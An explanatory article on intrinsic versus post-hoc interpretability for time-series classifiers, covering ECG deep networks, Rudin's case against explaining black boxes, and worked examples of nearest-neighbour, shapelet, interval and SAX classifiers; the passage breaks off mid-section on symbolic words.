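# Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability for time-series classifiers in medicine, finance and safety-critical systems

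## Time-series classifiers and the two ways of making them understandable

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a beating heart, the transactions of a bank account or the temperature of an engine. A time-series classifier is a program that gives a series a label from a fixed list, for instance "normal" or "atrial fibrillation". Instead of writing the labelling rule by hand, engineers usually collect series whose labels they already know and use a training procedure to adjust the program until its labels mostly agree with the known ones. The resulting classifier is often accurate, but its reasoning is often impossible for a person to follow. The two main solutions are to use a classifier simple enough for a person to follow, or to keep the hard-to-follow one and compute an explanation of its output afterwards.

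### An electrocardiogram and its label

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from the skin. A standard ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve "leads", each measuring voltage from a different direction. In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) describe a healthy beat as a small P wave before the upper chambers contract, followed by a tall QRS complex (its peak is the R) as the lower chambers contract, then a T wave as they relax. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers fire without coordination, so the P wave disappears and the gaps between beats become irregular.

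A computer stores the recording as a grid of numbers. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) presents about 21,800 twelve-lead ECGs, each ten seconds long with 500 measurements a second. Each ECG therefore has 5,000 numbers per lead and 60,000 in total. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) represents a series as *m* ordered observations, each holding *d* values. The series is univariate if *d* = 1, as in a single ECG lead, and multivariate if *d* is greater than 1. Each of the *d* strands in a multivariate series is called a channel. The full ECG has *m* = 5,000 and *d* = 12. The classifier is a function *f* that takes the whole grid and returns a probability for each possible label.

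Training accuracy is the share of correct labels on the series the program learned from, and test accuracy is the share on series held back until the end. Only test accuracy gives much indication of how the program will perform on new patients, because a large enough program can memorise its training set. The split needs care when one patient contributes several series. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, had between four and five ECGs per patient on average, and they divided the data so that no patient appeared on both sides of the split.

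A correctly measured test accuracy can still be misleading. In *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) tested their classifier on 827 recordings, 13 of which showed atrial fibrillation. A program that never reported the condition would have been right 98.4% of the time but useless. Their classifier detected ten of the 13 cases and raised no false alarms. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a little noise in the input would change the label, a gap that Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, consider serious for any critical task.

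### What a deep network does with the signal

The classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings were learned from about 2.3 million Brazilian ECGs. The network slides short filters along the recording, each a list of weights covering 16 consecutive samples, or 40 milliseconds. At each position, it multiplies the signal by the weights, adds the products, rescales the result and sets negative values to zero. Sixty-four filters turn the twelve leads into 64 new series, a second layer filters those, and so on through nine main layers, with the series getting shorter along the way. The last step combines what remains into a number between 0 and 1 for each of six heart abnormalities, and the program reports an abnormality when its number passes a threshold.

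Anyone could check any single step with a calculator. The trouble is that there are so many of them and that they have no names. A comparable ECG network in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* has 1,652,993 adjustable weights, and nothing in the training ties any one of them to a P wave or a heart rate. A model like this is a black box: too complicated for a person to follow. (The same term covers a simple model whose owner keeps it secret.)

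Older ECG software worked differently. It measured the waves and intervals first, and classified the patient from those measurements.

### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

A model has intrinsic interpretability when its own form lets a person follow how it reaches a label. The rules that Ribeiro and colleagues used to clean their training labels show what this could look like. They removed diagnoses of sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat) where the rate was below 100 beats a minute, sinus bradycardia (a slow one) where it was above 50, and bundle branch block (a conduction fault) where the QRS complex lasted less than 115 milliseconds. If a classifier consisted of rules like these, the full list would be a global explanation, which accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. "This patient's rate is 112, which is over 100, so the label is tachycardia" would be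 a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction. Both explanations would come directly from the rules, without a separate explanation method.

The network has no such list. Most of its mistakes were borderline cases, such as a report of bradycardia at a rate slightly above 50. A doctor who disagreed with the threshold in a written rule could change it, but the network has no explicit threshold to find. Theissler and colleagues point out, though, that even a supposedly transparent model may confuse users who don't know its terms, and QRS duration means little to most patients.

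A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output using a separate procedure, applied after training, that leaves the model unchanged. Bender and colleagues explained Ribeiro and colleagues' published network in this way. They computed an attribution, a score for each time point in each lead that estimates how much it contributed to the prediction, and coloured the ECG red where the evidence favoured the diagnosis and blue where it went against it. One coloured ECG is a local explanation. They then cut the recordings into single beats, aligned the beats and averaged the scores over 200 patients with atrial fibrillation and 200 healthy people, which is a step towards a global explanation. The R peaks were red in the patients, and the P waves were strongly blue in the healthy people, so a visible P wave seems to count against atrial fibrillation, which matches textbook teaching.

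Besides attribution, a post-hoc explanation can be a counterfactual, which is an altered version of the input that the model labels differently. Arends and colleagues give a related example, in which artificially shortening the interval between the P wave and the QRS complex raises the model's confidence in a normal rhythm.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, a heatmap might highlight the place where a P wave should have been. This would convince a cardiologist, because cardiologists look for missing P waves when diagnosing atrial fibrillation, but the network may have relied on the uneven spacing of the beats. Conversely, a heatmap that highlights a burst of electrical noise looks absurd, but if it is faithful, the hospital needs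 to know that the network relies on noise.

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) applied one attribution method to one ECG network using two software packages with matching settings. The two sets of scores disagreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.14 over the test set. In the example they show, only one package highlighted the M-shaped wave that marks right bundle branch block. Its explanation is clearly more plausible, but highlighting the M shape doesn't establish that it is also more faithful to the network.

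### Why a signal is harder to explain than a photograph

Researchers developed most explanation methods on images, where they rely on the viewer to recognize what is highlighted. In an example from Theissler and colleagues, a heatmap highlights the comb in a photograph of a rooster, and anyone can see that the classifier used a sensible feature. Few people can make the same judgment about a time series. Rojat and colleagues say that people understand photos and text instinctively but have no practice in seeing the world as a signal that varies over time. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) adds that even simple attribution scores are hard to interpret without domain expertise.

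Time-series classifiers are hard to explain partly because a single time point means very little. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) deals with presses that crimp metal parts together and record a curve of the force during each stroke. One reading on that curve may be as uninformative as one pixel in an image, and any fault shows in the shape of a whole stretch. Some methods therefore explain a label by a subsequence, or by a whole example series, instead of by scores for separate points.

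The informative part of a time series can also change position. An ECG recording can begin anywhere in the heartbeat, so the P wave may fall at sample 300 in one patient and sample 420 in the next, and "sample 300 mattered" then does not generalize across patients. The informative part can also vary in length. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) note in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that a natural walking cycle varies in length by at least 10% either way. Objects change position in photographs too, but a viewer can recognize a rooster's comb wherever it appears. For the ECG, Bender and colleagues had to find and align the beats before they could do any averaging, and even then they could not tell whether the R peaks mattered for their shape or their spacing.

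Sometimes the pattern isn't visible along the time axis. Cardiologists can name and point to the waves in an ECG, but nobody can read the waveform of a spoken digit. Peter and colleagues trained a network to tell male from female speakers by recordings of the word "nine", and it labelled every test recording correctly. Along the time axis, the attribution scores were scattered over the waveform's peaks and troughs, which was no use to a person. The scores for the same prediction became useful once Peter and colleagues expressed them by frequency, because the highest scores then gathered at the pitch of the voice, which typically lies between 165 and 255 hertz for women and between 90 and 155 for men.

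A diagnosis can also depend on several channels together. Right bundle branch block shows up in both lead V1 and lead V6, since both record the same heart. A heatmap can colour the two places but cannot show that the diagnosis rests on the pair. Arends and colleagues give the clinical example of a raised segment after the QRS complex in leads V2 and V3, which is not a sign of disease in itself but, together with opposite changes elsewhere, points to heart muscle short of blood. Scores that treat every point as a separate contribution miss this kind of reasoning.

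### When a wrong label matters

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong label can injure or ruin someone, and more so when nobody can catch the mistake. In medicine, Ribeiro and colleagues consider clinics and emergency units with no specialist to read the ECG, where an arrhythmia that the classifier misses may go undetected. In finance, a bank may use a classifier to spot fraud in an account's transactions; a false alarm can lock a customer out of money needed for rent, and a miss can let a thief empty the account. In manufacturing, a classifier may accept or reject each crimped joint based on its force curve, and a bad joint that passes could end up in the wiring of a brake. Rojat and colleagues see a need for explanation when a task is too complex for a simple, readable model and too critical for a model that nobody understands.

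### The UCR and UEA archives

Most of the evidence on time-series classifiers comes from two public collections, which contain few high-stakes problems. The UCR archive, named after the University of California, Riverside, began in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets and had grown to 128 by 2018. Before it existed, most papers tested a method on a single artificial dataset that the authors had made themselves. Each UCR dataset has a fixed split between training and test series, so that anyone can reproduce a result exactly.

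Dau and colleagues, who maintain the archive, acknowledge its weaknesses. The series tend to be neatly cut and aligned, and every one belongs to some class. One dataset contains cricket umpires' hand signals, for example, although an umpire isn't signalling for perhaps 99% of a match. Dau and colleagues also show how easily an author can mislead readers by choosing which datasets to report. A method that deletes the first quarter of every series beat the standard baseline on all of 20 hand-picked datasets, but won on 19 of the full 85 then available.

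In *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, Bagnall, Dau and colleagues (2018) added 30 multivariate problems with 2 to 1,345 channels each. UEA is the University of East Anglia. Three of the problems use ECGs, and the one on atrial fibrillation has 15 training and 15 test recordings, so one recording changes test accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The Epilepsy problem consists of wrist movements of healthy volunteers, some of whom were miming seizures. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) have since enlarged the collection to 133 problems and renamed it Multiverse. More than three quarters of these problems concern body movement or biological signals such as brain waves, and none of the eight categories is finance.

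Peter and colleagues also note that the datasets in both archives give the correct label for each series but don't identify the part of the series that makes it correct. Researchers can therefore use them to measure a classifier's accuracy, but not to check whether a heatmap highlights the right part of a series.

Researchers take roughly four positions on using classifiers for high-stakes decisions. Some would use only models that a person can read directly. Others accept a black box for its accuracy if its important decisions come with an understandable explanation. A third group builds interpretability into the deep network, for instance by making it compare each new ECG with learned examples. A fourth group relies on outcome testing, especially on patients or machines from places that supplied none of the training data.

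## The argument over using black boxes in high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for using only interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She calls a model interpretable when its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. By an "explanation" she usually means a second model fitted to reproduce most of the black box's outputs. This is narrower than post-hoc explanation in general, which also includes heatmaps computed from a network's own weights.

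### Rudin's five arguments

Rudin first argues that readable models are often just as accurate as black boxes. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, she finds that deep networks often do no better than much simpler classifiers. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

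The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A better test is a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, which told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the black boxes and the interpretable models.

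She also gives a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many different models to fit it almost equally well, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains something simple. This is a conjecture, and even where a simple model exists it can be hard to find. To find the three rules, an algorithm searched for the list that minimises

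(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this are computationally hard in the worst case, although this one took under a minute.

The second argument is that an explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box. Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so a user can't trust it. Even close agreement may be misleading. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found a significant coefficient for race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, reply that COMPAS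 seems to depend non-linearly on age, and that the evidence for a separate effect of race disappears once an analyst allows for this.

Third, explanations often leave out how the model uses the input. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A heatmap of an ECG has the same weakness. If it marks the R peaks in red, it doesn't show whether their shape or their spacing mattered to the model.

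Fourth, a black box is difficult to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor it in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Similarly, a doctor whose patient takes a drug that slows the heart wouldn't know how far to adjust a network's predicted probability.

The last argument is that a black box paired with an explanation model is complicated to operate and repair. If typists make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one. The developer also has to debug both models. Typing errors are hardly a concern with an ECG recorder, but the debugging problem remains.

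### The New York power grid

Rudin came to these views partly through a project at Columbia University with Con Edison, New York's power company, to rank manholes by their risk of fire or explosion. The records included dispatchers' free-text notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. Rudin reports that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the dataset. Performance improved much more when the team interpreted a model's results, found mistakes in the data or in their own assumptions, and reprocessed the data.

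*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes the tool that made this possible, which produced a profile of any manhole. Experts used these profiles to spot outliers and features that only appeared to be predictive. Previously, a case study of one manhole took days and was still incomplete, according to *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012). The tool could also give the reasons for each manhole's rank, because the models were mainly simple weighted sums of features that engineers understood.

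The team then ran a blind test on 2009 events in the Bronx, using a model trained without data from that year. Of 27,212 manholes, 18 had a serious event. The top tenth of the ranking contained eight of those 18 manholes. A random ordering would have placed about two there.

This is good evidence that a readable model was no handicap here and that engineers could use it. It's weaker evidence that readability caused the improvement, because no second team worked on the same records with a black box and a post-hoc explanation. The 1% figure also applies to data that people had already turned into meaningful features. Sensors on the main feeder cables produced time series, but the feeder models received summaries of them, such as the number of power disturbances in various periods before a failure. Rudin and colleagues thought that processing might matter less, and the choice of algorithm more,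 as data collection became automated.

### The case for explaining a black box

Rudin's advice is most useful to someone who is about to build a model. A hospital that buys an ECG recorder with a built-in classifier can't rewrite the supplier's software and may not be allowed to see it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest counterfactuals for such cases. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $1,000 less, and keep the rest of the model secret. Rudin objects that there are usually several changes that would get the loan approved, and that the bank doesn't know which is easiest for this applicant.

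Who supplies the explanation also matters, because post-hoc methods leave room for choice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns that a provider can pick the explanations that suit its goals without being detected. The case for post-hoc explanation is therefore much stronger when the hospital can run its own tests on the model. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) explicitly sets aside proprietary systems and defends explanations only for models that researchers can access.

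Rudin thinks secrecy persists because it is profitable. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both rules would put some pressure on the supplier of the ECG recorder but would not help the hospital that already owns one.

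Another defence is that explanations can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the black box alone. The heatmaps made experts more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This result covers only one task, and the paper also cites studies in which explanations increased over-reliance on the machine or made people and machine perform worse together. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that explanations help under some conditions, and that researchers need to find out which.

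Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives a more general philosophical defence. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, so a device that is not entirely faithful to a network may still help someone understand it. But the defenders disagree about what kind of understanding this is. Hatherley and colleagues value functional understanding, such as predicting how a change in the input will change the output. Páez thinks functional understanding falls well short of what explainable AI is supposed to provide.

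Partial explanations can also expose errors, and Rudin largely agrees with her opponents on this. She describes a network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and not anything medical about the lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Rudin and Carlson also say that explanations aren't always useless, because they sometimes show that a network relied on the wrong part of an image. Rudin may even be too confident in explanations here, since Hatherley and colleagues, who are on the other side of the argument, cite a study in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model relied on a spurious pattern.

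Finally, interpretable models are not always easy to understand. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which deals with financial decisions, notes that rule lists and decision trees become harder to follow as they grow. Three hundred rules about the shape of a heartbeat would be much harder to check than three rules about age and past offences.

### Must a faithful explanation equal the model?

Rudin argues that if a black box is too complicated for a person to follow, any explanation that a person can follow cannot be completely faithful to it. An explanation that captured everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model. Anyone who could follow the explanation could then follow the model too, and the black box would be unnecessary.

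This much seems right, but the step from "differs from the model" to "is wrong" is weak. An explanation can differ from a model by saying something false about it or by leaving things out. Suppose a list of three rules is offered as a replacement for an ECG network. The list gives a label for every recording, and wherever its label differs from the network's, it describes the network falsely. By contrast, anyone with access to the network can check the statement "flattening the P waves in this recording lowers the network's probability of a normal rhythm from 0.9 to 0.4" by running the altered recording. That statement can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything the network does.

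Rudin's own paper contains an example of a partial explanation that is perfectly faithful. She imagines a lending model that refuses any applicant who meets at least one of many conditions, such as "at least one recent delinquency AND high percentage of delinquent trades". The model might have hundreds of conditions, but the applicant needs to see only the one that applied, which is a complete reason for the refusal.

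This works because the designers built the model out of separate sufficient conditions, which an ordinary neural network doesn't have. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more modestly that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but that standard training optimises only for prediction, so nothing guarantees that the variables in an explanation are the ones that produce the output. This objection is harder to answer than Rudin's because it doesn't depend on every explanation being false, and defenders of post-hoc methods must give evidence in each case.

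Her 90% example also needs qualifying, because the black box gives its own label for each patient, so a user can see when the substitute model disagrees and ignore the explanation. Cases where the two agree for different reasons are more dangerous, as may have happened with race and COMPAS. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) says that a simplified substitute explains the original only if someone has established a connection between them. Matching labels alone do not establish that connection.

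Oh replies that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, and that accepting one kind of simplification is analogous to accepting the other. The analogy is imperfect.

Mistakes in a simplified explanation of a network can easily go unnoticed because they don't affect the network's test accuracy. When a rule list simplifies heart disease, however, its mistakes do show up in test accuracy, and the rules are still what produced the patient's label.

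### What a partial explanation can justify for one patient

Suppose a network labels a recording "atrial fibrillation", and a faithful heatmap shows that it relied on the places where P waves should have been. The doctor has learned something about the network, but not necessarily about the patient. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show that a model works the way the phenomenon does. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the model.

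Oh and Jin are writing about scientific discovery, but their point also applies to clinical diagnosis. The network's record on similar patients gives the doctor some reason to believe the label, and the heatmap shows her where to look on the ECG. If she looks and finds no P waves, her evidence is the ECG itself, and she can defend the diagnosis on grounds any cardiologist would accept.

She could do this even if the heatmap were unfaithful and the network had used the uneven spacing of the beats. Hatherley and colleagues accept that a good justification need not be the actual reason for a decision, but add that such a justification can't reliably guide action. If the next patient had no P waves but a regular heartbeat, the doctor would wrongly expect the network to report atrial fibrillation.

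Partial explanations are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a faithful heatmap highlights electrical noise, the doctor has good reason to set the label aside and repeat the recording. But even if it highlights medically relevant waves, the network may still depend on something the heatmap leaves out.

Researchers can deal with this uncertainty by running a further study. Oh describes a project on type 2 diabetes in which explanations of a network trained on pancreas tissue highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers tested the hypothesis this suggested by measuring the distances and adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. They found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. A doctor with one patient can do something similar only if there is time for another test.

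Even with readable models, if many are about equally accurate, choosing a different one could give the same patient the same label for a different reason. Rudin regards this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But it also means that a rule can be exactly what the model computed without being the medical reason for the patient's condition.

### Meaningful features and raw signals

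Rudin makes her claim about accuracy most strongly for structured data with meaningful features, and much of the dispute over time series depends on that condition. A raw ECG does not meet it. Rudin names images and sound as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect performance, and Rudin and Carlson include "raw time series measurements" among the data for which one may want a neural network. In a talk reported in AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), Rudin described raw and tabular data as two different worlds and said that neural networks were the only technique that then worked on raw data.

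An ECG can be represented as a raw signal or as a short table of meaningful features, such as heart rate, QRS duration and the presence of P waves. Rudin's claim applies to the table, but the argument is then about who or what extracts the features, how accurately, and what information is lost.

For example, her group's seizure score, 2HELPS2B, estimates the risk of seizures in critically ill patients from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Brief rhythmic discharges count for two points, and five other findings, including a previous seizure, count for one each. A total of zero means a risk below 5%, three means 50%, and six or more means about 95%. An algorithm chose the findings and the points, but doctors can memorise the whole model.

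However, most of these findings are patterns in the recording that neurologists train to recognise, so a person has already done the difficult reading before the score is calculated. To automate the whole process, a hospital would need a program to find the discharges in the raw EEG, and that program might well be a deep network. The score would still be readable, but its inputs would come from a black box. Even so, a neurologist could check each reported discharge against the recording, which is impossible with a single unexplained probability.

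Feature extraction also discards whatever its designers didn't think to measure. Advocates of black boxes say that neural networks find hidden patterns in the discarded information. Rudin answers that an interpretable model might find the same patterns if its designers make it flexible enough, but only measuring accuracy on real signals can confirm this.

Rudin's other answer is to build domain knowledge into the network. She and Carlson describe a network for brain recordings whose filters are constrained to pick out frequency bands and patterns of activity across the brain, both of which neuroscientists already use. The network learned to tell recordings made before a treatment from those made six and twelve months after it. Researchers could plot the frequency range and location of each of its ten learned features, one of which was stronger before treatment than at either later date.

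Rudin's group built a neural network that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. For example, it labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. The comparisons are part of the computation that produces the label, so they are not post-hoc. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a person who sees that it matched two heads may not know why. Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum, and these networks are much less interpretable than a list of three rules.

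## How traditional interpretable classifiers reach and show a decision

Rudin's three rules use ages and past offences, which are already listed in a table. A heart recording has no such ready-made features, so a simple classifier first needs a way to compare or measure the signal. It can compare the whole series with stored examples, search for a short telltale shape, summarise fixed stretches, or translate the signal into strings of letters. Each approach shows the user something different. Larger versions of each have been developed over the years, and some are about as hard to read as a deep network.

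### The most similar past case

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training series with their labels. Given a new series, it finds the closest stored one and copies its label. The difficulty is defining "closest". The obvious measure adds up the squared differences between two series at each time point, but this works badly when the same event happens slightly later in one of them.

Suppose the new series is A = (0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0), and the program has stored B = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0). C is A delayed by one step, but the squared point-by-point differences from A add up to 4 for B and 10 for C, so A gets B's label.

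Dynamic time warping (DTW) avoids this by allowing one point to pair with several. Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016), in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, define it with a grid whose cell (*i*, *j*) holds the squared difference between point *i* of one series and point *j* of the other. A warping path runs from the cell for the two series' first points to the one for their last points. Each step moves forward by at most one point in each series and never goes back. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of cell values along any such path.

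For A and C, the path with the smallest total distance pairs A's opening zero with both of C's opening zeros, then 1 with 1, 3 with 3 and 1 with 1, and then both of A's closing zeros with C's closing zero. That distance is 0. B has no value that matches A's 3, so its distance from A stays at 4, and A now gets C's label.

A program can find the exact path with the smallest total distance by filling in the grid cell by cell. But for one ECG lead with 5,000 measurements, the grid has 25 million cells, and the program needs a new grid for every stored recording. Programs often limit the warping to a fraction *r* of the series length. With *r* = 0.1, points in a ten-second ECG can pair with points up to one second away.

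The limit on warping also matters in medicine. Without it, DTW can even out the irregular gaps between heartbeats that indicate atrial fibrillation, because stretching a flat section of baseline adds almost nothing to the DTW distance.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows the user the most similar past case and its label. A doctor can compare the two ECGs side by side. Le Nguyen, Gsponer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Time Series Classification using Linear Models and Multi-resolution Multi-domain Symbolic Representations*, object that the neighbour doesn't show which parts of the series were important for the decision. A program could draw the paired points and the distance between each pair to show where the two recordings differ. But the label also depends on every other stored recording being further away, which one pair of ECGs can't show.

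### A shape that is present or absent

A shapelet is a short subsequence whose presence or absence helps to tell classes apart. The program usually cuts it from one of the training series. To check whether another series contains it, the program slides the shapelet along, computes the distance to every window of the same length, and keeps the smallest. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SigTime*, write this as

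SeqDist(*S*, *T*) = min Dist(*S*, *s*′), over all windows *s*′ of *T*.

Dist is normally the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Here is the shapelet (1, 3, 1) sliding over A and B:

| Time points | Window of A | Distance | Window of B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | (0, 1, 3) | 3.00 | (0, 1, 1) | 2.24 |
| 2–4 | (1, 3, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 2.00 |
| 3–5 | (3, 1, 0) | 3.00 | (1, 1, 0) | 2.24 |
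| 4–6 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.16 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.16 |

The smallest distances are 0 for A and 2 for B, so a threshold of 1 separates them. C, the delayed copy, also has a distance of 0, because the shape can occur anywhere in the series.

The program chooses the shapelet and threshold that best separate the training series by class, as measured by information gain. A group with a share *p* of one class and *q* of the other has entropy −*p* log *p* − *q* log *q*, which is zero when the group contains only one class. Information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their size. With five series of each class and base-2 logarithms, a perfect split gains 1 bit, while a split that puts one series from each class in the wrong group gains only 0.28 bits.

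To build a shapelet tree, the program finds the shapelet with the highest gain, splits the training series into two groups, and repeats the search within each group. To label a new series, it starts at the top of the tree and goes left or right at each node, depending on whether the series' distance to that node's shapelet is below the threshold.

For each decision, the user can see the shapelet drawn over the part of the series it fits best. *Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (2019), whose method learns shapelets inside a neural network, adds a scatter plot of all the series by their distances to the two most important shapelets. The plot shows whether the new series lies among members of a single class.

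Huang and colleagues consider shapelets among the most direct forms of interpretability, because a clinician can judge by eye how well a shapelet fits a segment of a new recording. They also point out that shapelets miss the overall structure of a series. No short shape captures the uneven rhythm of atrial fibrillation, for example. A missing P wave is also hard to show, because the display can only show the best match, and the label would depend on that match being poor. Le Nguyen and colleagues add that some algorithms produce different shapelets each time they run on the same data, so a doctor who retrained the model might get a different explanation.

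### Normalising each window

The distances in the table are calculated from raw values. Shapelet programs usually normalise the shapelet and each window first (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023, *Bake off redux*). They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that the comparison depends only on shape. The shapelet (1, 3, 1) becomes (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), and so do (101, 103, 101) and (1, 1.2, 1).

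Normalizing each window helps if poor electrode contact shrinks the whole signal or if the baseline drifts. But it removes evidence when the diagnosis depends on the signal's height. For example, if a window falls entirely within a raised segment after the QRS complex, subtracting the mean removes the elevation that a cardiologist would look for.

The flat window (1, 1, 1) in B has a standard deviation of zero, so the program can't divide by it. One solution is to turn flat windows into (0, 0, 0). B's smallest distance from the shapelet is then 1.73, and the threshold of 1 still works.

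But if a little noise turns the window into (1, 1.001, 1), its distance to the shapelet after normalisation drops to 0, and B gets A's label because of a fluctuation too small to see on a chart. To prevent this, the program must also treat nearly flat windows as flat. Someone has to choose the cut-off, and that choice can change the label of a recording with a loose electrode, but the picture shown to the user doesn't include the cut-off.

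### The mean, variance and slope of a stretch

Interval classifiers measure fixed stretches of the series instead of searching for a shape. Between time points 2 and 4, A has a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 0.89, B has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, and both have a slope of 0. The rule "if the mean of points 2 to 4 is above 1.3, choose A's class" separates them, and following it requires only knowing what a mean is.

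The Time Series Forest is the simplest classifier of this kind that Middlehurst and colleagues describe. For each decision tree, it picks about √*m* intervals at random from a series of length *m* and computes the mean, variance and slope of each. The tree then learns thresholds on these numbers, and the forest takes a majority vote. For a single ECG lead of 5,000 points, each tree uses about 70 intervals and 210 numbers.

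Because the intervals stay in the same place in every series, the method suits data that are already aligned. Middlehurst and colleagues give the example of measuring the alcohol in a bottle by shining light through it. The ethanol shows up in the near-infrared part of the spectrum, while the bottle's shape, colour and label affect the visible part, so a classifier does better using only the near-infrared. The method should also suit the force curve of a crimping press, which starts afresh with every stroke. It doesn't suit an ECG that can begin anywhere in the heartbeat, unless someone aligns the beats first.

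Readable statistics can also expose a faulty dataset. Bagnall and colleagues found that ECG200, a widely used set of heartbeats in the UCR archive, had a formatting error that allowed every series to be classified perfectly from its sum of squares. If a series has a mean of zero, its sum of squares is its variance times its length. An engineer who read "if the variance of the whole heartbeat is below this value, the patient is ill" would probably question the rule. The same shortcut would be much easier to miss inside a large forest or a neural network.

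Later interval classifiers are less simple. One of them, DrCIF, uses about 25 statistics instead of three, and computes them on the original signal, the changes between successive points, and the strength of different frequencies. A statistic of part of a frequency plot is harder to explain to a doctor than the mean of a stretch of the signal.

### Turning a signal into words

Dictionary classifiers translate a series into short strings of letters, called symbolic words, and then treat it much like a text. Symbolic Aggregate approXimation (SAX) normalises a window, cuts it into equal segments and replaces each segment's mean with a letter. With four letters, the boundaries are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, which would divide normally distributed values equally among four bands, labelled from *a* for the lowest to *d* for the highest.

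If we cut A into three segments, the normalised means are −0.31, 1.09 and −0.78, which gives the word *bda*. B has normalised means of 0, 1 and −1, which gives *cda* (a value on a boundary goes into the higher band). The program can tell A and B apart by the first letter, although they differ only at the third time point, which is in the middle segment. The middle letter is *d* in both words. The first letter differs because A's tall peak raises the average of the window, which makes its beginning lower by comparison. A person who read the letters literally would therefore look for the difference in the first segment instead of the middle one.

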